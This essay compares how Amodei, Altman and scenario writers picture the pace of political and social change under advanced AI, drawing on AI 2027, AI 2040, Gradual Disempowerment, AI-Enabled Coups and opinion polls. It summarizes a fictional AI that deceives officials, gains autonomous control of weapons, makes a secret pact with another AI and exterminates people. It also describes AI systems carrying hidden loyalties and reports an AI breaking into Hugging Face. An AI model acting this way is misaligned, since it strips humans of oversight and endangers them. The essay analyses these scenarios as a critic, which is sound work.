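In a January 2026 essay, Amodei explained that *Machines of Loving Grace* had described a civilization that had already made it through the dangerous period, and that he now wanted to write about the period itself. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* similarly calls the first essay a travel brochure and the second a survival manual. This distinction is mostly fair, since the 2024 essay is about what could happen if everything went right and the later ones are about why it might not.

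His remedies also changed less abruptly than it seems. In January he asked for light rules but said stronger evidence could justify much more, and in June and September he cited new evidence. A reader can think he waited too long without thinking he contradicted himself.

But his plans from 2024 and 2026 can conflict. In 2024 he wanted democracies to use a lead in AI to gain military superiority, and a slowdown uses up some of that lead. The plans are compatible only if the lead is longer than the delay, or if export controls or an agreement slow China too. A delay of a few months makes little difference to the medical forecast, which has a range of 5 to 10 years. The decade of slower progress that some of his critics might want would be much harder to reconcile with that forecast.

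Altman's texts are harder to reconcile. In December 2025 he was almost certain that OpenAI would build superintelligence within ten years. In November 2026 he said he would rather never build it than lose control. Both can be true if he is almost certain that OpenAI will find a safe way to build it, but the November statement gives no evidence for such confidence. In an August 2026 interview, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026), he still said that "society and the model will evolve together", much as he had written in early 2025, but by the end of November he wanted a limit on the model.

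## Scenarios in which politics and culture speed up too

By late 2026 Amodei and Altman both wanted limits on AI so that people could keep up with it. Other writers have imagined futures in which government, work and culture speed up too. In these scenarios, some institutions get better at making decisions and some hand their decisions to machines. Others break down, and a crisis or a small group then makes changes in weeks that would normally take years. People are most likely to stay in control if institutions get better at making decisions, but few of the scenarios rely on that alone.

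### A government that acts every two months

The most detailed scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI takes over AI research. By September 2027, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. The government is much slower, but it makes a major decision about every two months.

| Date in the scenario | Decision | Who makes it |
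|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Give OpenBrain a military contract | Defense Department |
| February 2027 | Leave OpenBrain in private hands; launch cyberattacks on China's AI project after a theft | President |
| May 2027 | Require security clearances within two months | Defense Department |
| August 2027 | Tighten chip exports, wiretap OpenBrain's staff, plan strikes on Chinese data centers | White House |
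| October 2027 | Put officials on a committee that oversees OpenBrain | White House |
| November 2027 | Shut down five rival AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain | President (in one of two endings) |
| February 2028 | Waive the usual red tape for robot factories | President (in the same ending) |

Most of these steps rely on powers the president already has. Congress contributes little except subpoenas and, in one ending, payments to displaced workers. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts can't stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. Even in 2028, when new drugs arrive weekly, they move through the Food and Drug Administration at a speed that is unprecedented but still "excruciatingly slow". The scenario therefore keeps part of the split between fast technology and slow society,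 but the fast part of the government acts without waiting for the slow part.

This is the best-argued part of the scenario's politics, since officials can usually act under existing law faster than a legislature can write new law, and fear of China gives the president a reason to hurry. The merger of November 2027 is much less convincing. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that taking the rival companies' data centers would be a political and legal nightmare if the companies' chief executives resisted. So they have the companies agree, accept token payments and file no lawsuits within about a month.

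Courts could also act quickly against a president who tried this without the owners' consent. Harry Truman seized most of the American steel industry in April 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later.

### Handing decisions to machines

In October 2027, the joint committee has to decide whether to keep using an AI that seems to be working against its makers. It votes 6–4 to continue in one of the scenario's two endings and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

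If it continues, officials soon have only formal control over decisions. By December, nearly everyone with access to OpenBrain's latest AI talks to it for hours a day. In 2028 officials almost always accept its recommendations, and American generals let it operate weapons without human approval because it has convinced them that China is building terrifying weapons of its own. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty that is secretly a bargain between themselves. In mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone.

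Meanwhile, the AIs think about 200 times as fast as people, so they live through about a century in half a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that is long enough for the AIs' own institutions and ideologies to rise and fall. Human leaders still appear to be in charge, so a visitor in 2029 might conclude that American politics had hardly changed, although people had already lost control of it.

This ending requires an AI that is hostile and extremely persuasive. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued that people could lose control even if no AI plotted against them. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI will outcompete one that doesn't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less need to please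 its citizens. AI can also produce more and more of what people read and watch. Each change makes the others harder to resist, since rich companies can lobby governments and shape opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues give no dates, and the process they describe is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover. Their argument that each step would be voluntary is strong, because firms and officials already delegate work to AI when it saves money. It is less clear that a state would abandon its citizens once it no longer needed their taxes. Many governments funded by oil are unaccountable, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. This suggests that the arrangements people make while they still have bargaining power matter a lot.

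*A History of the Future*, published on L Rudolf L's blog No Set Gauge, covers similar ground. The deliberately very specific story follows current trends from 2025 to 2040, with AI taking over most white-collar work and robots then transforming the physical economy. The wiki entry *L Rudolf L* quotes a description of this as an "extremely slow takeoff" that also assumes researchers will solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Even so, the change takes only fifteen years, half the length of a thirty-year mortgage. The story is useful for working out what one development might lead to, but its vividness isn't a reason to think the events are likely.

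The economist Robin Hanson imagined a much faster change in *The Age of Em* (2016). Ems are computer emulations of particular human brains. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, and the em economy doubles in size every month or so. Hanson guesses that this era might last a year or two on the calendar, which a typical em would experience as one to two thousand years.

Hanson uses fairly standard economics to derive a society of ems, or emulated human brains. Anyone can copy a good worker, so wages fall to about the cost of running an em, and most ems are copies of a few hundred hard-working people. But human institutions don't speed up. Ordinary people live outside the em cities, mostly on investments, while the em civilization rises and may be replaced by something else. The premise has also held up poorly, since by December 2026 nobody had emulated a human brain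 and AI trained largely on human writing had already arrived.

### Institutions that break

In April 2025 the think tank Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They point out that anyone who seizes power needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and either group can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners had tanks in Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the parliament. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, they might not refuse.

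Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. A head of state could insist on military AI that is loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the government later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy or hacking. To prevent these dangers, Davidson and colleagues want developers to check models for hidden loyalties and share powerful capabilities among several institutions.

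The mechanism is well argued. It makes coups more likely to succeed, and possible in countries where too many people would now refuse to take part, but it doesn't really make them faster, since they already take only days. The preparation would be slow because a government would first have to give AI control of weapons or essential offices, which could take years of ordinary procurement. Legislators could use that time to insist on safeguards, if they noticed the problem.

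New Consensus' *Imagine* describes a breakdown that leads to rapid reform rather than tyranny. An AI bubble collapses, AI takes millions of jobs, banks fail, and storms and fires devastate communities. In response, voters elect a fictional president, Kate Park, who by May 2029 has completed the most remarkable first hundred days in American history. Her government can act quickly because the planning was already done. New Consensus' *The Mission for America* is a real blueprint for a ten-year national mobilization, written for whoever becomes president in 2029.

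Politics has sped up in a crisis before. In Franklin Roosevelt's first hundred days in 1933, Congress passed about fifteen major laws, including a banking act that went through both chambers in one day, before most members could have read it. But Roosevelt had huge majorities in Congress. A crisis makes voters want action without making them agree on what to do, and a president with a narrow majority could have an excellent plan and still pass little of it.

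### Institutions that decide better

The AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, published the most detailed hopeful scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes the deal. The two countries would license all new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones and move them to data centers that each side could inspect. They would then raise the limit on AI's abilities together, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post and some of the plan, gives several reasons not to pause for much longer, including that treaties tend to fall apart. Plan A has to be fairly quick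 partly because its authors don't trust the countries to keep cooperating for fifty years.

Alexander says openly that America makes only good decisions in this story because it was written that way. Other countries behave as they normally might. In the story, America chooses well because voters, politicians and journalists come to trust AI forecasters, which would show convincingly which policies work and how bad the alternatives are.

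Politics could speed up too. The researcher Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he expects AI to bring big changes to government. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster about a project to halve how often people catch colds. The answer took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources, but he would have to wait until 2040 to see whether it was right. AI advisers can quickly build a track record on questions that resolve in weeks, but the most important political questions often take decades to resolve.

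Better advice could also make power more unequal. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* expects AI companies and governments to have a big advantage in developing such tools, because they will have the best models. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* proposes producing cheap forecasts as a public good, which would at least give voters a way to check officials' claims.

A more modest idea in Plan A may be easier to copy. When AI takes most white-collar jobs, Americans get a yearly dividend tied to the production of computing power. In Alexander's account, the dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Legislators would struggle to agree on a 64-fold increase in two years, but they only have to agree on the formula once. Many governments already use a formula to link pensions to prices.

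Even with the slowdown in Plan A, change would be faster than at any time in history. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Plan A starts with better human decisions, but around 2040 governments hand AI the "sovereignty layer", which includes final control of nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep making day-to-day policy.

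Some parts of culture stay slow even in these scenarios. In an online discussion of the plan, a co-author at the AI Futures Project wrote that most people would take "two generations at a minimum" to accept technology that made them or their children more intelligent. Amodei expects most of a century's medical progress in much less time than that.

The hardest step to believe is the agreement with China. The first treaty limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons came in 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favorable review, expects AI to make political decisions more thoughtful on roughly the plan's schedule, but notes that the improvement arrives only just in time. It also doubts that the two countries could easily agree on how many robots each may build, since any formula would favor one of them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement complained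 that the plan assumes that by 2028 political leaders will see AI much as safety researchers do, and that it leaves out the possibility that the government might take over the companies.

Other proposals would speed up politics by helping people agree. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* that an AI mediator could write statements that small groups of British people would endorse on divisive issues. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. That is a small advantage in quality, but an AI could mediate thousands of groups at once.

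Taiwan has tried something similar. In March 2024 about 450 citizens spent a day discussing online fraud in video meetings run with the help of AI, and that July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law. Since the discussion took only a day and the legislation about four months, faster discussion can't save much more time. It might make people readier to accept the result, though, and acceptance often takes longest.

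The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, held a 2022 contest for scenarios of this kind. Entrants described a hopeful but plausible 2045 in which AI had matched human abilities for at least five years. In *Peace Through Prophecy*, one of the finalists, governments make better choices with the help of prediction markets, where people bet on what policies will achieve. But the contest rules stipulated that there had been no major war and that the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance. Entrants could therefore describe better institutions without showing that politics would survive long enough to build them.

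### *AI 2027* and the events of 2026

Kokotajlo and colleagues made their scenario specific enough to check. In November 2025, they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AI that matches people at nearly everything, but that their median forecasts were later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July the figure had risen to about 75 percent. The scenario's crisis of October 2027 would come in early 2029 at the slower pace, or in the summer of 2028 at the faster one. In August the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

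Skeptical forecasters at FutureSearch have also moved closer to the scenario. In 2025 they studied the project's model and expected slower progress, partly because they thought governments would intervene. A year later, they thought many of its specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality. METR's very uncertain estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is close to the roughly twofold speed-up that *AI 2027* gives for March 2027.

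The political predictions have a more mixed record. In the scenario, the Defense Department quietly hires the leading AI company in late 2026. In reality, the department publicly announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million in June 2025. China also merges its AI companies' research by the end of 2026 in the scenario, but Alexander still listed Alibaba and DeepSeek as separate developers in July 2026.

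The scenario did well on chips. It predicted that China would smuggle in Nvidia's GB300 chips, and in November 2026 AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed reports that unapproved GB300s had turned up in Chinese data centers. Nvidia also stopped shipping AI chips to four Southeast Asian countries after the United States tightened its rules, nine months before new restrictions take effect in the scenario. These were fairly safe predictions, because the United States had been tightening its chip controls since 2022 and smugglers had been evading them.

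The most informative comparison is between how governments react to alarming news in the scenario and in reality. In the scenario, a newspaper reveals that OpenBrain's AI may be out of control, and within the month federal officials are helping to oversee the company. In July 2026, OpenAI itself announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face. California took almost four months to sue. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, as the AI Futures Project reported, but a hearing gives officials far less control than an oversight committee with power over a company. The real incident was less frightening than the fictional one, so this isn't a fair test of how a government would respond to the scenario's crisis. Still, it suggests that technology has kept closer to the scenario's schedule than politics has.

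That fits a broader pattern in forecasts of AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions over 18 months and found that superforecasters, the public and AI researchers had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only a little. Their record may make readers more willing to trust what they write about society, but Todd's scores don't show whether they predict politics well.

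The other scenarios are harder to check. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* dates Plan A's first big political step, an AI Transparency Act, to 2027, and Kate Park doesn't take office until 2029. L Rudolf L's very slow takeoff looks less likely after the acceleration of 2026, at least in mathematics and AI research, but most of his story is still in the future.

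### When the plot needs events

A scenario can speed politics up because a story in which committees postpone decisions is dull, just as an essay can leave politics out because it would complicate the argument. *AI 2027* has an entry for nearly every month of 2027, and something has to happen in each one. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next. That is a good way to find consequences, but writers are rarely satisfied with the answer "nothing much", even though it is often correct in politics.

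In Plan A, AI starts improving itself explosively soon after the handover in 2040. Alexander says he chose this timing just for narrative flow, and that waiting until 2100 would be fine if the AIs needed that long.

Detail also makes a story less likely to come true as a whole. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that vague claims are more likely to be right, but specific ones are valuable even when each is improbable. If each of the table's seven rows of government decisions had a 70 percent chance of following from the ones before, all seven would happen about 8 percent of the time. Readers can still learn from the scenario, but they should give much more weight to the general pattern, such as presidents acting without Congress, than to any particular vote.

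Scenario writers may also prefer futures with major change. The Centre for Future Generations' *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* presents five scenarios for the next decade, all involving major transformation. The Centre argues that current AI is enough to guarantee this, and it may well be right. But if nobody writes a scenario in which institutions change little, readers can't judge from the scenarios how likely that outcome is.

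Removing a political event from a scenario can show whether it is only there for the plot. If the committee in *AI 2027* had argued for six months without voting, OpenBrain would probably have kept using the suspect AI, and the story would have ended much as it does after the vote to continue. Only the ending in which people survive depends on fast politics, because it requires a committee that can change course within weeks.

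## Why an author might depict a familiar society

An author might depict a familiar society because they expect one, or because they think it will suit their readers. If Altman has good evidence that people change their habits slowly, readers can learn something about the 2030s from his picture of them. If he keeps society familiar because he thinks strange futures frighten people, the picture mostly reflects his beliefs about his readers. Authors rarely explain which kind of reason they had, but Amodei says more than most.

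### Amodei's stated reasons

Amodei begins *Machines of Loving Grace* by explaining why he and Anthropic usually talk about AI's risks and not its benefits. He thinks AI companies that praise AI can seem like propagandists, or seem to be distracting people from the downsides. He dislikes the grandiosity of AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He also wants to avoid "sci-fi" baggage. He thinks talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes people take claims about AI less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about which futures are desirable and how social problems will turn out.

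None of these reasons for saying little about the benefits is directly about how fast society changes. But he promises to avoid the same pitfalls in the essay, and they seem to have shaped it. For example, he deliberately leaves out mind uploading, though he also gives a factual reason, that it probably won't arrive within the 5 to 10 years he covers.

Avoiding science fiction vocabulary helps only partly. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, an admiring response written in January 2025, points out that Amodei's definition of powerful AI will sound like science fiction to almost everyone outside the field. A familiar setting, with today's courts and companies, also contains assumptions about society, just as a story about space colonies does, but readers are less likely to notice them.

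In January 2026 Amodei added a political reason. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people worried about AI used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable and left the issue polarized and gridlocked, so his sober tone is partly a way to get policies passed. Zvi objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that labels such as "quasi-religious" lower the standing of people who are more worried than Amodei.

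### Whether "tame is good" is a forecast or a wish

In the second footnote of the 2024 essay, Amodei tells readers who find his predictions tame to "touch grass", internet slang for spending more time in the real world. He adds that "tame is good from a societal perspective", because he thinks the pace of change he describes is already near the limit of what society can absorb.

This combines a value judgment with an estimate of how much people can tolerate, and neither is a prediction. A doctor who says a patient can safely take two tablets a day isn't predicting that the patient will take two.

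To turn the footnote into a forecast, Amodei would need to explain what will keep progress below the limit. Most of the essay relies on limiting factors such as slow-growing cells and missing data. But how fast cells grow has nothing to do with how much change voters will accept, so it would be a lucky coincidence if these factors held progress to roughly the fastest pace that society can absorb. The footnote makes more sense as a forecast if people will choose to restrain the technology.

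On LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, a commenter on Amodei's essay who works at Anthropic took the footnote to mean that things could go much faster, but that humanity probably doesn't want them to and so is likely to get something tamer. For example, AI advisers might recommend a long period of reflection, or the politicians who controlled the most advanced AI might not want much upheaval. Another commenter replied that stopping such a valuable technology would take unprecedented international coordination. A third couldn't see how this fit with Amodei's view that powerful market forces drive AI.

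The employee called the essay an honest reflection of what Amodei believes, but saw a 50 to 60 percent chance of much wilder outcomes than it describes, such as uploaded minds, within about ten years of powerful AI. The employee also agreed that Amodei should have said whether he was assuming a deliberate slowdown.

If he was, the calm would require governments to agree on limits, and enforce them against companies and rival countries, within a few years of powerful AI. The footnote is therefore best read as a wish that Amodei may have expected people to act on. This reading fits his later campaign for slower AI.

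### Reasons of method

An author may also keep society familiar because there are too many ways it could change to describe them all. Amodei covers five areas, from biology to work. If each could change slowly, moderately or quickly, there would be 3⁵, or 243, combinations. He simplifies by taking the areas in order. In the section on governance he assumes that health and poverty have gone well, and in the section on work he assumes that governance has too. This is a sensible way to organize an essay, but it leaves out the effects of later areas on earlier ones, such as how changes in government in the fourth section might alter the medical timetable in the first.

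Limited expertise is another good reason to depict a familiar society. Amodei has worked professionally in biology and neuroscience, calls himself an informed amateur in economic development, and would like a group of specialists to write a better version of the essay. That helps explain why he gives a range of years for biology but so few figures for politics. But an author who doesn't know how politics will change should say so, since readers can easily mistake silence for a prediction that it won't. Amodei does admit that he lacks clear answers about work.

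An executive may also think it isn't his place to design other people's politics. Amodei concedes that his vision contains "values and political choices that not everyone will agree with". Altman wants society to decide the "broad bounds" within which people may use AI. An AI executive who published a constitution for the 2030s would deserve more suspicion than one who left the job to voters.

Still, an author can describe a decision without saying how it should be made. Arena Magazine asks how the Food and Drug Administration would handle drugs designed for a single patient, which can't go through an ordinary clinical trial. It complains that Amodei "only gestures at" the problem of reforming such institutions. His restraint is also selective, because he prescribes a foreign policy in which democracies use AI to gain military superiority.

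### The motives critics allege

Critics suspect that the familiar setting is meant to calm people. James Pethokoukis, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (2025), calls Altman's essay a "strategically-timed counternarrative to mounting AI anxiety". He points to Amodei's recent warning of 20 percent unemployment and to Pew research in which 17 percent of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56 percent of experts. Pethokoukis argues that Altman makes radical change easier to accept by treating wonders as routine.

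Timing is weak evidence, though. Worrying news about AI appeared almost every month in 2025, so an essay published on nearly any date would have looked like a response to it. Pethokoukis himself finds the "gentle" thesis fairly plausible because important technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity. That history is relevant to whether the picture he largely shares with Altman is true.

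Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the message is aimed at regulators. He finds it hard not to read Altman's closing wish for an uneventful passage through superintelligence as "don't worry", followed by "so don't regulate me". But he also suggests a more sympathetic motive, that Altman wants to avoid making enemies. The journalist Matt Yglesias had wished Altman would name the new policies he thinks a richer world could consider. Mowshowitz replies that some of these policies would sacrifice things people hold sacred, and that anyone who names them before the choice is forced will be attacked for no benefit. If Altman proposed replacing public pensions with a share of AI profits, for instance, pensioners would be furious now about a choice that might never arise.

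An author with this second motive would stay quiet about politics even if he expected enormous political change. So Altman's silence about specific policies is almost no evidence that he expects stability.

An author might also depict a familiar society to appeal to customers. Fast Company Middle East's *What's up with all the tech titan manifestos?* notes that manifestos traditionally come from outsiders, such as the exiled Karl Marx, whereas these come from people who run some of the richest companies in the world. It explains that they still need others to supply capital, pass favorable regulations and buy their products. They describe AI as inevitable, but something inevitable wouldn't need a manifesto. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted more than 1,000 American reactors by 2000, and in March 2026 there were 96. If public consent can make that much difference, a company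 has good reason to describe a future that people would accept. A bank, for example, will more readily buy AI that seems to fit its existing organization.

Others think investors are the real audience. The Verge's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI will lead to a utopia* (2024) calls Amodei's essay "a pitch for investors" and notes that Anthropic was reportedly hoping to raise money at a $40 billion valuation. Karpf (2024), in *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word*, notes that OpenAI announced $6.6 billion in new funding the week after Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, and argues that the company's main product is stories.

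An author might depict a familiar economy to appeal to investors, who want to hear about powerful technology but also need a society in which their shares will still be worth something. This explanation fits Amodei less well, because he writes that the present economic system will eventually stop making sense.

Karpf's broader argument implies that the important effect of an essay about 2035 is on who gets to make decisions today. In *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, his response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, he calls technological optimism "a shield" that lets powerful people be judged by their ambitions instead of their records. In September 2026 he was promoting his book *Vaporware, Inc.: How Silicon Valley Sells the Future to Control the Present*.

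### Visions of technology as visions of society

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed a more general version of this idea without assuming that anyone is insincere. *Containing the Atom* (2009) compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Americans mostly imagined the atom as a danger that a responsible government had to contain, while South Korean leaders imagined it as a means of national development. Jasanoff and Kim call these pictures sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared visions of a desirable future that include how society should be organized as well as what the technology will do.

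Their comparison makes it hard to regard a familiar society as a neutral background. If an essay shows AI curing diseases while today's companies, property laws and governments remain in place, it also shows today's owners keeping control of AI. The author may approve of that or may never have thought about it. In a 2015 book, Jasanoff added that an imaginary can begin with one person's vision and spread through power or coalition building. Chief executives are unusually well placed to spread their visions. The Ideas Letter's *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley* says that technology leaders' investment portfolios "function as philosophical arguments", because these leaders can fund the futures they describe.

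The concept is less useful for explaining a particular essay. Nearly every picture of the future includes some social order, so finding one in Altman's doesn't reveal why he chose it.

### What the public wants

Critics are right that there was anxiety to calm. Recent polls differ in their details, but all find that Americans think AI is moving too fast. The table combines figures from RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

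| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

In another poll, from May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent said too fast. In its next poll, a few weeks later, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed. Pollsters differ too much for their polls to show whether opinion changed during the year. Pew, for example, recorded 16 percent as not sure.

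Support for caution looks even stronger when a question offers only two options. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports a 2025 Axios Harris poll in which 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if that slowed progress. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported in December 2025 that 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Few people would say they want companies to get AI wrong, so the questions about pace are probably a better guide.

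None of these questions is about how fast society should change, but other polls give a hint. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 8 in 10 respondents to the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Many Americans apparently want slower technology and a more active government, which is nearly the opposite of fast technology in a slow society.

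If the essays were meant to reassure the public, they seem to have had little effect. Gallup (2026) found that only 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31 percent the year before. But opinion might have been worse without the essays. Platformer argues that AI leaders helped create the public's hostility by saying for years that the technology was imminent and dangerous. Altman gave such warnings for about a decade, which was a poor way to keep people calm if that was his aim.

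### What framing does to readers

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether a familiar setting makes readers more accepting of AI. In the nearest work on AI, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. So framing can change what people believe about AI's future, at least briefly.

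Research on climate change is more relevant to familiarity. Irina Feygina, John Jost and Rachel Goldsmith (2010) found that people who strongly defended the existing social system were usually less willing to help the environment. In a small experiment, they told some participants that protecting the environment would preserve the American way of life, and this largely removed the resistance. If the effect also applies to AI, a familiar society would appeal most to readers who dislike social change.

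Paul Bain and colleagues (2013) asked people to imagine society in 2050 after a change such as legal marijuana or successful action on climate change. The best predictor of support for the change was whether they expected people to become warmer and more moral. Expected effects on crime, inequality or technology predicted support less consistently. Altman's line about people still loving their families addresses this concern with warmth and morality, though there is no reason to think he chose it because of the research.

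Authors can also keep a future familiar because invented societies tend to put readers off. *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, on the blog Cold Takes, gives the example of the novel *Walden Two*, whose characters work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on hobbies. Few readers long to live there. An author who mentions only families and lakes lets readers imagine their own lives with some improvements.

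In a direct and inexpensive experiment, researchers could give half the readers Altman's passage about the 2030s as he wrote it and the other half a version without the line about families and lakes. They could then ask everyone how likely their job and the constitution are to survive until 2040, and whether they support stricter rules for AI. If the first group expected more stability in jobs and law, the line would be reassuring readers about things it doesn't mention.

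### How to test for a motive

Even if the line reassures people, that wouldn't show why Altman wrote it, because a sincere optimist and a salesman could both write the same sentence. Suppose a sincere author would depict a familiar society 70 percent of the time and a calculating one 90 percent of the time. A reader who first thought the two equally likely should raise the probability that the author is calculating from 50 percent to only about 56 percent.

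Selection can produce the same result as deception, because people who expect AI to wreck society are less likely to found AI companies. Chief executives may therefore be sincere and still be a biased sample of opinion. Amodei thanks Yglesias, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and many Anthropic employees for reviewing drafts, so some of his caution may have come from them.

Readers who already suspect an author's motives may overlook passages that don't fit their suspicion. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements seem like "hustles" or "pitches" and describes his essay *The Gentle Singularity* as claiming that AI has no real downsides. But the essay says that whole classes of jobs will disappear and that serious safety problems remain.

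A better test is to compare what one author tells the public, lawmakers and investors at about the same time about a specific question, such as what share of office jobs will remain in ten years. If Altman told investors that AI would soon replace most office workers and told the public that jobs would change slowly, strategy would be the obvious explanation. If he gave all three the same answer, he would probably be sincere, though he might only be careful to keep his message consistent.

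Critics have often made the accusation without doing this work. In *What's going on with OpenAI's messaging?*, Ozzie alleged that OpenAI gives different audiences incompatible messages, including that it isn't making anything dangerous. One commenter asked where the company had ever said that. Another thought the summary was roughly accurate, but Ozzie had not included quotations that would settle the question. The journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz have since collected much more evidence about Altman in a 16,000-word *New Yorker* article. Lawfare describes the article as covering how he sells OpenAI's products to investors, the public, regulators and world leaders.

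The available comparisons of Amodei's statements to different audiences are suggestive but mixed. In October 2024, a LessWrong commenter noted that the word "extinction" appeared nowhere on Anthropic's or Amodei's websites. Yet in 2023 Amodei had raised the possibility of existential risk in written testimony to the Senate and signed a public statement about extinction. If anything, he was more alarming to lawmakers than on his own site, which doesn't fit the theory that he wanted to keep regulators calm. In a later interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said he felt obligated to warn about the risks because the benefits could be so great.

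OpenAI described a stranger future to investors than Altman did to the public. Before its 2025 restructuring, the company warned investors that it might be hard to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence. That is a much bigger social change than anything in Altman's passage about families and lakes. But companies have legal reasons to warn investors about every conceivable risk, and OpenAI's website had also warned the public about human extinction. A fair comparison would have to account for what each audience asks about, what the law requires, and honest changes of mind.

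Proving an author's motive would not settle whether the author's picture of society was right. The Verge was skeptical of Amodei's essay partly because the AI of 2024 couldn't reliably count the letter R in "strawberry". Two years later, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Perhaps Amodei was trying to attract investors, but that had no bearing on whether AI could prove theorems. His hopes for society also need to be judged separately from his motives. A chief executive might describe slow social change to keep customers comfortable and still be right about how slowly it will come.
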